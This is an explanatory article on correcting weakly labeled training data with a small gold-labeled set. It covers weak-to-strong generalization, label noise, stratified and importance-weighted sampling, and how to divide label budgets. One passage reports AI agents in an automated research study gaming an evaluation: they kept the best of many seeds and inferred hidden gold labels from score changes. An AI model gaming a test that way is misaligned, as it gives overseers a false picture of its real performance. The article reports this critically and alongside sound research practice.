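# Using a Small Set of Trusted Labels to Correct a Large Weakly Labeled Training Set

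## A few trusted labels and many weak ones

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples paired with answers, called labels. A label might be the name of the object in a photograph, the better of two chatbot replies, or a judgment of whether a solution is correct. Reliable labels take time and expertise to produce, so people who train models often use less reliable ones from a smaller model, an AI judge, a few hand-written rules or hurried annotators, and accept that many will be wrong. If they can also check a small number of examples carefully, they have to decide how to use those few good labels to reduce the harm from errors in the rest.

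A gold label is one that someone has checked carefully enough to treat as correct. A weak label comes from a cheap source that is often wrong. The examples with gold labels make up the trusted set, and those with only weak labels make up the weakly labeled pool, which is usually far larger. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) describe a typical case in which a web scraper labels images from their metadata and experts annotate a small number of images by hand. They also point out that a trusted set usually exists already, because developers gather reliable labels to validate and test their models.

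Suppose that a weak model has marked 20,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and that half of the answers really are correct. An expert picks 400 of them at random, checks each one, and finds 200 of each kind. Set against the weak model's marks, the expert's verdicts look like this:

| | Weak model marks "correct" | Weak model marks "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
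| Truly incorrect | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The weak model is right on 180 + 140 = 320 of the 400 answers, so it is 80% accurate. It passes 30% of the bad answers and fails 10% of the good ones, so it is lenient. If the same rates hold among the 19,600 answers that nobody has checked, about 3,920 of those weak labels are wrong: 2,940 bad answers with a pass and 980 good answers with a fail. The expert still doesn't know which labels are wrong.

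Checking all 20,000 would settle the matter, and that may only take enough money if the task is easy, but it may be impossible if the task is hard. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and hiring more reviewers might not help. Gold labels also tend to be most plentiful where people need them least. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, note that labels are abundant for well-studied benchmarks and scarce elsewhere. In mathematics, they had many labeled problems from MATH, a standard collection, but few from AIME, a harder school competition.

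### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, were interested in the extreme case, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They had no such model to experiment on, so they put a small model in the place of the human. Weak-to-strong training means training a strong student on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the student ends up better than the supervisor. Their experiment needs three models:

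1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model. The researchers fine-tune it (that is, train it further on one task) with gold labels, then run it on fresh examples to produce weak labels.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model. The researchers fine-tune it on the weak labels alone.
3. The ceiling is the same large model after fine-tuning on gold labels. Its score stands for what the strong model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the labels.

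The usual yardstick is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the first model and the third that the second one covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The gap recovered is 0 when the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as it would have with gold labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with gold ones. The gap recovered is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42.

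The ratio includes any advantage the student had over the supervisor before training. In one setting reported by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor averages 43.1% on sets of multiple-choice questions, while the student starts at 73.8%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels brings the student to 74.7%, and training on gold labels brings it to 81.2%. By the formula above, the student has recovered 83% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's own starting point, which gives 12%. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the ceiling is barely better than the supervisor, because the denominator is close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. Such figures are best read next to the raw accuracies.

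Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. They used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude, and tested them on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, students recovered only about 10%. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict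 the weak labels, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, though it did not help in every setting.

Later work has surpassed those numbers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, and their best result was 0.23. Nine AI agents working on the same problem then found a method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Nearly complete recovery is therefore possible on some datasets with small models, but it is less clear whether this carries over to large ones.

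In all of these experiments, the researchers had many gold labels, which they needed to train the supervisor and the ceiling and to score all three models. Someone with 20,000 weak labels and 400 checked ones cannot train a proper ceiling, and so cannot compute the performance gap recovered. But they can use the 400 checked labels for the student, which never sees a gold label in the strict setup.

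### Soft labels

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class. A weak label can keep those probabilities (a soft label) or record only the most likely class (a hard label). If the weak model gives one answer a 0.95 chance of being correct and another a 0.55 chance, hard labels record both as "correct". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and reward modeling. For chess, they used hard labels, taking the move that the weak model rated most likely.

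With two classes, the loss on a single example (the quantity that training pushes down) is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where q is the weak supervisor's probability that the answer is correct and p is the student's. Le and colleagues use the same formula for preferences between two replies. Take q = 0.7. A student that also outputs 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, while a student that outputs 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, so a doubtful label discourages a confident student. This is useful to the extent that the supervisor is doubtful in the places where it is often wrong.

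The loss is lowest when p equals q, so a student that fully minimized it would copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, naive training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a recovered gap of zero. In practice, the data are finite and the student has already learned a great deal in pretraining. How far it outperforms its supervisor then depends heavily on the kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes.

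### Three kinds of label error

Under uniform error, every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. For example, a software fault that flipped one label in five at random would produce uniform error and leave the labels 80% accurate.

With class-level noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. For example, a weak model might pass each bad answer with probability 0.3 and fail each good one with probability 0.1, regardless of the answer's content. This model would be 80% accurate on the 20,000 answers.

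Input-dependent error varies with the example. A weak model might catch nearly every slip in a two-line answer and miss most of the slips in a two-page proof. The table of 400 could look the same in this case, because it lumps all the bad answers together. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the common-sense reason to expect such errors, which is that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to get a wrong label. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this kind of noise as the better model of real annotation mistakes. Burns and colleagues put their own weak models' errors in this category and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

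If weak labels are wrong 20% of the time across all answers, or 10% of the time for one class and 30% for the other, the most common weak label for any one kind of answer is still correct. A student trained on enough of these labels can average out the errors. But if the weak model marks most flawed long proofs as correct, the most common label for a flawed long proof is wrong, and adding more weak labels reinforces the mistake.

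Burns and colleagues tested this by holding the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong. The recovered gap varied widely. When the errors fell on random examples, students often kept improving throughout training. When they fell on the examples with the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn, students learned the errors much faster. In an extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that revealed the weak model's label, making it trivial to copy. The average recovered gap fell from around 0.2 on the unaltered tasks to 0.002. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) reach a matching conclusion, proving that a student can outperform its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

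A weak supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a student will learn from it. Li and Cai (2026) show this exactly in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, for squared error and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student filters out the largest errors only when it can't represent them.

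Li and Cai show that even close study of the weak labels can fail to reveal whether training on them helped. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different true labels. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student worse than that supervisor in one world and better than it in the other. In at least one of these worlds, any procedure that uses no gold labels must be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped, even with unlimited unlabeled data. A limited number of gold labels can supply the missing information, which is perhaps the clearest argument for paying for some.

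### What the gold labels are for

There are several ways to use the expert's 400 verdicts. The obvious one is to train on them, alone or together with the weak labels. Another is to estimate how often the weak model errs on each class, as in the table, and adjust the training accordingly. A third is to use them to choose among the weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network on labeled examples to predict whether a weak label is right, then keep only the labels it scores highest. Evaluating the finished student also requires gold labels.

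Gold labels used to train the student or to pick a method can't also provide a fair test. A student that has trained on an answer may have memorized the verdict, so its score on that answer is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other 19,600. Using the gold labels only to pick a method can also inflate the score. Suppose someone trains twenty versions of the student, all of them truly 80% accurate, and scores each on the same 400 answers. Each score has a standard error of two percentage points, so the best of the twenty will come out near 84% by luck (somewhat less if the versions tend to make the same mistakes), even though it is no more accurate than the rest.

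In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students often got better early in training and then worse as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the step with the best score on the gold test labels raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a method. Wen and colleagues let AI agents submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, which, as the researchers admit, turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the run that scored best. Others changed their prediction on one test example at a time and inferred the gold label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues concluded that anything found this way must be tested on entirely separate datasets.

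## Drawing the trusted set and keeping part of it for testing

In the running example, the expert picked 400 of the 20,000 answers at random, so every answer had the same 2% chance of being checked. A random draw has no systematic bias, so a rate in the sample differs from the rate in the pool only by chance. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for the weak model's 80% accuracy, and about 3 for its 30% rate of passing bad answers, which is estimated from only the 200 bad answers in the sample. However, common cases use up most of the labels. A topic that makes up 1% of the pool gets about four gold labels, too few to show how well the weak model handles it.

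### Stratified sampling

The expert can instead divide the pool into groups, called strata, for example by topic, weak label or the weak model's confidence, and draw at random within each one. If each stratum's share of the gold labels matches its share of the pool, plain averages remain unbiased, and no group can be over-represented by accident.

The weak model marks 60% of the answers "correct", so a sample of 400 stratified by weak label contains exactly 240 of those and 160 of the rest. If the expert wants to estimate the share of the pool that is truly correct, fixing the group sizes lowers the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.0, because that share is 75% among answers marked correct and 12.5% among the rest. Simple random sampling would need 640 labels to reach the same standard error. Stratifying barely improves the estimate of the weak model's accuracy, because it helps only to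 the extent that the groups differ in the quantity being estimated, and accuracy is fairly similar in the two groups (75% and 87.5%).

More elaborate designs often add little. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) hid the human judgments from three preference datasets and 19 question-answering systems, then revealed only those each design selected. Proportional sampling within ten bands of an automatic judge's score was hard to improve on. In their main comparisons, the best fixed linear correction using the same scores cut the mean squared error by only a further 1 to 5%.

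Taking extra labels from some strata can help more. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), one condition for large savings is that the AI judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. But Liu and colleagues found that unequal allocation could also increase the error when scores were confident but human judgments varied widely. Learning the allocation from a small pilot and then moderating it helped for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference comparisons.

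Unequal allocation also distorts raw averages. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked an AI judge on 135 items per score, spread evenly across the judge's score levels to cover borderline cases well. According to the paper, agreement on such a sample does not represent the judge's average agreement over the benchmark.

Known sampling probabilities undo this bias. Suppose the expert checks 200 answers with each weak label. There are 12,000 passed answers in the pool and 8,000 failed ones, so each gold label stands for 60 answers in the first case and 40 in the second:

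| | Gold labels | Each stands for | Estimated number in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, truly correct | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Passed, truly incorrect | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Failed, truly correct | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Failed, truly incorrect | 175 | 40 | 7,000 |

In the raw sample, the weak model passes 50 of 225 bad answers, or 22%. Applying the weights gives 3,000 of 10,000, the true rate of 30%.

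The general rule is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, use as their starting point. If example *i* had probability πᵢ of getting a gold label, the estimate of the average of some quantity *y* over a pool of size N is

(1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the checked examples.

Weighting the training loss on each gold label by the same 1/πᵢ makes the gold examples represent the pool in training too. The method requires that every example had some chance of selection and that the expert recorded that chance.

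### Sampling where the model is uncertain

If the weak model gives one answer a 0.95 chance of being correct and another a 0.55 chance, checking the second will usually be more informative. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) introduced a method that checks uncertain examples with higher probability. The estimate starts from the model's predictions for the whole pool and adds the errors found in the checked examples, each divided by the probability of checking that example. In the paper's experiments, this could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need.

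Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that the ideal probability of checking an example is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of example. The model's confidence is only a proxy for that error, and overconfidence can seriously harm the estimate. If an answer with a 0.2% chance of being checked is checked and found wrong, that one mistake counts as 500. Uncertainty sampling gave noisier estimates than random sampling on survey data about a presidential candidate when the predictor was trained on little data.

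Their remedy is to mix the two designs. With an equal mix, every answer in the running example has at least a 1% chance of being checked, so no gold label stands for more than 100 answers. Li and colleagues estimate the best mixture from early labels and allow for errors in that estimate. In their experiments, the mixture was essentially never worse than either design alone.

These methods usually use an independent coin flip to decide whether to check each example, so the number of checks is unpredictable. If the average is 400, the number typically varies by about 20 either way. Skalnes and Oberst instead redraw until the sample has exactly the intended size, adjusting the underlying probabilities to compensate. They prove that, in large samples, the variance is never higher than with coin flips. They note that simple random sampling can still do better if the predictor is very bad.

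If the expert checks only the 400 most uncertain answers, the weak model looks much worse than it is. Weighting can't correct this because the other 19,600 answers had no chance of being selected. This may still be a reasonable way to pick training examples, which is how Mallen and Belrose (2024) used it in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*.

### When the class balance differs

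Often the trusted labels already exist, perhaps from an older benchmark, and nobody knows the sampling probabilities. The trusted set may then differ from the pool in its class balance, its inputs, or how the weak supervisor errs. *Biquality Learning* (2023), which covers training on trusted and untrusted sets together, calls a change in class balance "prior shift" and a change in inputs "covariate shift".

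Suppose that the expert's table comes from the original pool, where half of the answers are correct, and that only 20% of the answers in a new pool of 20,000 are correct. If the weak model's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same, it labels 3,600 of the 4,000 correct answers and 4,800 of the 16,000 incorrect ones as "correct". A weak label of "correct" is then right in 3,600 of 8,400 cases, or 43%, down from 75% in the original pool. A weak label of "incorrect" is right 97% of the time, up from 87.5%.

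The transition matrix has not changed, because it describes how the weak model treats answers of a given class, however many there are. The chance that a weak label is right also depends on the size of each class. By Bayes' rule, if *s* is the share of correct answers in the pool,

P(truly correct | marked "correct") = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.3(1 − s)).

We can recover *s* from the new pool's weak labels alone. The weak model passes 42% of the new answers, so s = (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges and tests it on a simulated judge with the same error rates as the running example. The simulation kept the true share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the gold-labeled data. The correction based on the transition matrix remained unbiased,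 while methods that carried over the gold set's class balance, or its chance that a weak label is right, became biased.

The damage can be large. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that flags sudden price moves as economic announcements, and compared its flags with official calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every flag was real. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 9% of the flags were false. On business days 6 to 16, only about 10% of which had an inflation report, 82% of the flags were false. Someone who validated the program on the meeting dates and Fridays would expect about 95.5% of its flags to be real on the other days, but only 18.3% were, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted.

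### When the inputs differ

The transition matrix estimated on the trusted set is only safe to use on the pool if each class has the same mix of answers in both. Suppose that the weak model passes 10% of bad short answers and 50% of bad long ones, and that half of the bad answers in the pool are long. It then passes 30% of the bad answers in the pool. If only 20% of the bad answers in the trusted set are long, the estimate from the expert's labels will be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

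Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each trusted example the weight

w(x) = p_pool(x) / p_trusted(x),

which is how common that kind of input is in the pool, relative to the trusted set. Here short answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 50% = 30%, as it should be.

Weighting reduces precision because a few heavily weighted examples now dominate. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 320 of the 400 trusted answers are short and 80 are long, the effective sample size is 256, so the weighted set is roughly as informative as 256 answers drawn from the pool.

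Importance weighting fails if the trusted set contains no long answers, as may happen when an expert can only judge the easy cases. Every short answer gets the same weight, so the effective sample size is the full 400, but the estimate is 10% instead of 30%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a milder form of this problem in reweighting one chatbot's logged replies to estimate the quality of other chatbots. After the weights were stabilized, the effective sample size rose from under 1% of the sample to over 80%. Yet the estimates put pairs of chatbots in the right order only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because the logs held too few of the replies that the other chatbots would typically give.

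Poor coverage can also harm the weak supervisor if it learned from gold labels on different kinds of inputs than the ones it labels. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and used them to label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the strong student performed worse than its supervisor.

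One can test for a mismatch in inputs by training a classifier to tell the trusted set from the pool. The expert mixes the 400 trusted answers with 400 random ones from the pool, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and scores it on the other half. The classifier can use the weak labels as well as the text, which helps to reveal a difference in class balance. If the sets match, it will be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so an accuracy above 55% suggests a mismatch. In the example with long and short answers, a classifier that looked only at length would be right 65% of the time. If the classifier gives an answer probability *c* of coming from the trusted set, that answer's importance weight is (1 − c)/c. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, since the classifier may have missed a difference that matters.

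### When the weak supervisor errs differently

The classifier cannot detect a change in how the weak supervisor errs on similar inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes an AI judge that graded two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

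The harm is greater when the weak labels are less informative, because the correction divides by the gap between the pass rates for good and bad answers. In the running example, this gap is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. For the biology judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

The relationship between inputs and weak labels can also change over time. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained models on weak labels from experiments that perturbed RNA in human cells. For a simple linear model, the rank correlation between predictions and weak labels was 0.44 under the original conditions, 0.40 when the training data came from another cell line, and 0.01 on measurements taken five days later. The study had no gold labels, so it could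 not measure how accurate the predictions were.

The direct check is to collect some gold labels from the new pool. Landesberg and Narayan do this for each new chatbot, testing whether the average gap between the gold labels and the calibrated judge's scores is zero. Three ordinary variants passed, and a deliberately unhelpful chatbot failed. With 100 fresh labels in the running example, the average gap between gold and weak labels has a standard error of about 4 points, so the audit would miss a small change.

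Enlarging a trusted set does not make up for drawing it from the wrong source. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used error rates from 288 audited rows to correct an apparent difference of 11 points between two conditions. The corrected difference was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Auditing more rows would narrow that interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the audited rows resemble the data of interest.

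### Dividing the gold labels

The gold labels are needed for fitting, for choosing among methods and settings, and for the final test. It makes sense to set the test labels aside first, drawn at random from the pool where the student will be used. The expert can then choose the rest in whatever way suits training. The test answers should also be removed from the weakly labeled pool so that the student can't memorize their weak labels.

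Model selection needs relatively few gold labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested methods for training on weak labels across eight language datasets. Using more than around 30 gold labels per class for selection usually brought little further benefit. Choosing settings by their score on weak labels was no better than choosing at random. In the running example, 30 per class means 60 labels, which give each score a standard error of about 5 points. Sixty labels are therefore too few to rank similar versions of the student, but may be enough to avoid the bad ones.

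Any gold label that influences training belongs to the fitting part, even if the student never trains on it directly. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analyze methods that use a small trusted set to set the weight of each noisy example. They prove that, for very wide networks and under certain assumptions, training drives the loss on the trusted set close to zero. A good score on that set is therefore not evidence that the student will do well on other data.

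One possible division of the 400 labels is 240 for fitting, 60 for selection and 100 for testing. Cross-fitting avoids withholding so many labels from fitting. The expert splits the labels into five parts of 80, fits on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. Every label is then used for both fitting and testing, but never for a prediction about itself. The expert has to choose any settings again in each round, without using the held-out part.

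Cross-fitting requires five training runs, and it evaluates students that had 320 gold labels rather than the final student, which has 400. The five runs also share most of their data, so their scores are not independent. With a large student, it may be more practical to cross-fit only a component that is quick to train, such as a small model that predicts which weak labels are right, and to keep a separate test set for the student.

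### What the final test can detect

At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 test labels has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and a score on 400 has a margin of about 4. A comparison between two students can be more precise if both answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the difference in their scores depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right.

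Let D be the share of such answers and n the number of test labels. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(D/n). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times as large:

| Answers on which exactly one student is right | Detectable with 100 labels | Detectable with 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | out of reach | 3.1 points |
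| 10% | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

With 100 labels and 5% disagreement, a student that was right on every answer where the two differed would lead by only 5 points, less than the 6.3 that the formula requires. With 400 labels and 10% disagreement, the students differ on 40 answers, and the better one has to be right on about 29 of them. If each student were tested on a separate set of 400 labels, the smallest detectable difference would be about 8 points at this level of accuracy, however similar the students were.

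Many corrections for label noise may improve a student by only 2 or 3 points. An expert with 400 gold labels could not reliably confirm such a small gain, even by using all of them for testing, unless the students trained with and without the correction disagreed on very few answers.

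## Training on both sets, or on gold labels alone

An expert with 400 gold labels and 19,600 weak ones can train a student without correcting anything. There are three simple ways to do it:

1. Gold-only training uses the gold labels and ignores the rest.
2. Weak-only training uses the weak labels. The gold labels serve at most to choose settings and to decide when to stop.
3. Weak-then-gold training starts with the weak labels and continues with the gold ones.

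A correction method is worth the trouble only if it beats all three with the same gold labels.

Gold-only training has few examples to learn from. Weak-only training has plenty, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its theoretical framework, that the result need not approach the truth however many weak labels there are. Weak-then-gold training aims to teach the model most of the task with the weak labels, then remove some of its errors with the gold labels.

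Pooling the two sets in the running example would make gold labels 2% of the data, and the wrong weak labels would outnumber them by almost ten to one. Zhu and colleagues tried pooling, as well as a version in which half of every training batch was gold. Training on the weak labels first and then on the gold labels beat both in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Ten gold labels per class

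The eight datasets in that study cover text classification, relations between entities in a sentence, and finding names in text. The weak labels came from keyword lists and other hand-written rules, and were right between 55% and 81% of the time on the six classification tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested five methods: plain weak-only training, one that learned a weight for each weak example, one that rewrote the weak labels, and two that had the model retrain on its own predictions.

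Earlier papers reported impressive results for weak-supervision methods, but they used gold validation sets, often with thousands of examples, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Training directly on those validation sets beat the weak-supervision methods in all but one case.

Zhu and colleagues then used smaller gold sets to compare COSINE, one of the best of the five methods, with models trained on the gold labels alone. COSINE used the gold labels for validation, while the gold-only models needed no validation set because their settings and number of training steps were fixed. With fewer than five gold labels per class, COSINE did better. With ten per class, gold-only training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, did better than COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. On the relation tasks, gold-only training often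 needed 10 to 20 labels per class. For finding names, 50 gold sentences were enough on one dataset and 400 on the other, where COSINE had over 100,000 weakly labeled sentences.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to COSINE, which was never trained on gold labels. When the researchers continued training the weak-supervision methods on the gold labels, most improved, but the elaborate ones no longer outperformed the simpler ones. Simply training on the weak labels and then on the gold labels matched or beat both COSINE and the method with learned weights on every task, with much less computation.

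Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated part of the experiment. The table gives their scores for the three baselines on five of the datasets, in percent, with 5 and with 50 gold labels per class:

| Task | Classes | Gold only (5) | Weak only (5) | Weak, then gold (5) | Gold only (50) | Weak only (50) | Weak, then gold (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
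| Business reviews | 2 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Question types | 6 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| Chemical relations | 10 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

With 5 gold labels per class, gold-only training is the worst choice on every task. With 50, it beats weak-only training on every task and is within about 3 points of weak-then-gold training. With 5 gold labels per class, the gold stage of weak-then-gold training seems to have lowered scores somewhat on news topics and film reviews, although those scores varied by several points from run to run.

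Gold labels that contradict the weak ones help most in the second stage. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of gold labels that agreed with the weak labels. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%. In the running example, agreement is 80%. The expert could reach 50% by training on the 80 corrections and only 80 of the confirmations, but that would discard 240 gold labels. The experiment compared sets of equal size, so it doesn't show that discarding labels would help.

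Pretraining is much of the reason weak-only training works. Early in training on weak labels alone, a model pretrained on about 100 billion words fit the true labels better than the weak ones. A small model pretrained on a million words fit the weak labels faster and had difficulty exceeding their accuracy.

### Harder tasks need more

Zhang and colleagues argued that the older datasets make weak labels look less useful than they are. Most have only a few classes, all of similar size, and require no special knowledge. They measured usefulness by the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which gold-only training catches up with the better of weak-only and weak-then-gold training. On four of six older datasets, the crossover point was below 200 labels in total.

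They then assembled harder tasks and took more care over the rules that produce the weak labels. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories, gold-only training needed more than 1,000 gold labels to catch up. On Claude9, which looks for unfair terms in online contracts, it had not caught up even with all 200 available gold labels.

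The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two studies count labels differently. A thousand gold labels on Banking77 is only about 13 per class. Weak labels still helped a lot when there were fewer gold labels than that. With about 250 gold labels, training on the weak labels and then the gold ones got 75% of the test questions right, compared with 57% for training on gold labels alone. With 1,000, the scores were 86.5% and 84.9%.

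The benefit of weak labels can also become negligible before the crossover point. On Amazon31, weak-then-gold training beat training on gold labels alone by 2.5 points with about 360 gold labels, but by only 0.7 with about 1,450. The curves had not crossed, but few people would write rules for 31 product categories for so small a gain.

For Claude9, whether weak-then-gold training beats gold-only training depends on the measure. With all 200 gold labels, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.4% and 91.3%. But over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so a model that always guesses that class looks accurate. Zhang and colleagues instead used macro-averaged F1, which scores each class on how many of its members the model finds and how many of its detections are right, then gives all classes equal weight. By that measure, weak-then-gold training led by 0.58 to 0.35. A random sample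 of 200 contains fewer than 20 sentences from all the rare classes together, so gold-only training has few examples of those classes to learn from.

Better weak labels also raise the crossover point. On the chemical relations task, Zhang and colleagues revised the rules with the help of a doctoral student in neuroscience. The rules' labels were then right 63% of the time, up from 55%, and the crossover point, measured by F1, rose from about 800 gold labels to about 1,600.

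The running example has 200 gold labels in each of its two classes, well above ten per class. But the number of classes is a crude measure of difficulty. A model may need many examples to learn to tell "correct" from "incorrect" in long proofs, even though these are only two classes.

### Dividing a budget

Rules and AI judges are not free, so it may be better to ask how many labels of each kind to buy. Mallen and Belrose assumed that a gold label costs ten times as much as a weak one. Their weak model was Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and their student was Llama-3 with 8 billion. For each budget, they tried various mixtures of labels, training the student first on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. The budget also covered the validation examples.

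They found that the best choice of labels depends on the budget. With a very small budget, the student needs as many examples as possible, so it is best to buy only weak labels. For example, spending a budget of 65 entirely on weak labels gave an average accuracy of 70% over three question-answering datasets. With a medium budget, a mixture is best, because one can buy enough weak labels that more would add little, but not enough gold labels to rely on them alone. With a large budget, it is best to buy only gold labels.

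| Budget | Best accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Approximate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | 77% | 0.9 | 1,200 weak, 135 gold |
| 1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | 420 weak, 980 gold |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0 | 4,097 gold |

The exact mixture may not matter much near the middle of the range. At a budget of 1,025, a variant that chose gold examples by the student's uncertainty also reached 82%, but with a weak share of 0.9, or roughly 4,900 weak labels and 540 gold ones. The relative price of the labels matters more, since buying only gold labels was already best at 1,025 when a weak label cost half as much as a gold one.

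These budgets leave out the 8,000 gold labels that Mallen and Belrose used to fine-tune the weak model before it produced any labels. Those would cost almost twice as much as the largest budget. A developer who had to buy them could train the student on them instead, and 4,097 gold labels were enough to make weak labels unnecessary. Even if the weak model labeled all 50,500 new examples available, including the cost of its gold labels would raise the cost of each weak label from 0.10 to 0.26. The three regimes therefore apply to people who already have a weak supervisor or can use one that somebody else has trained.

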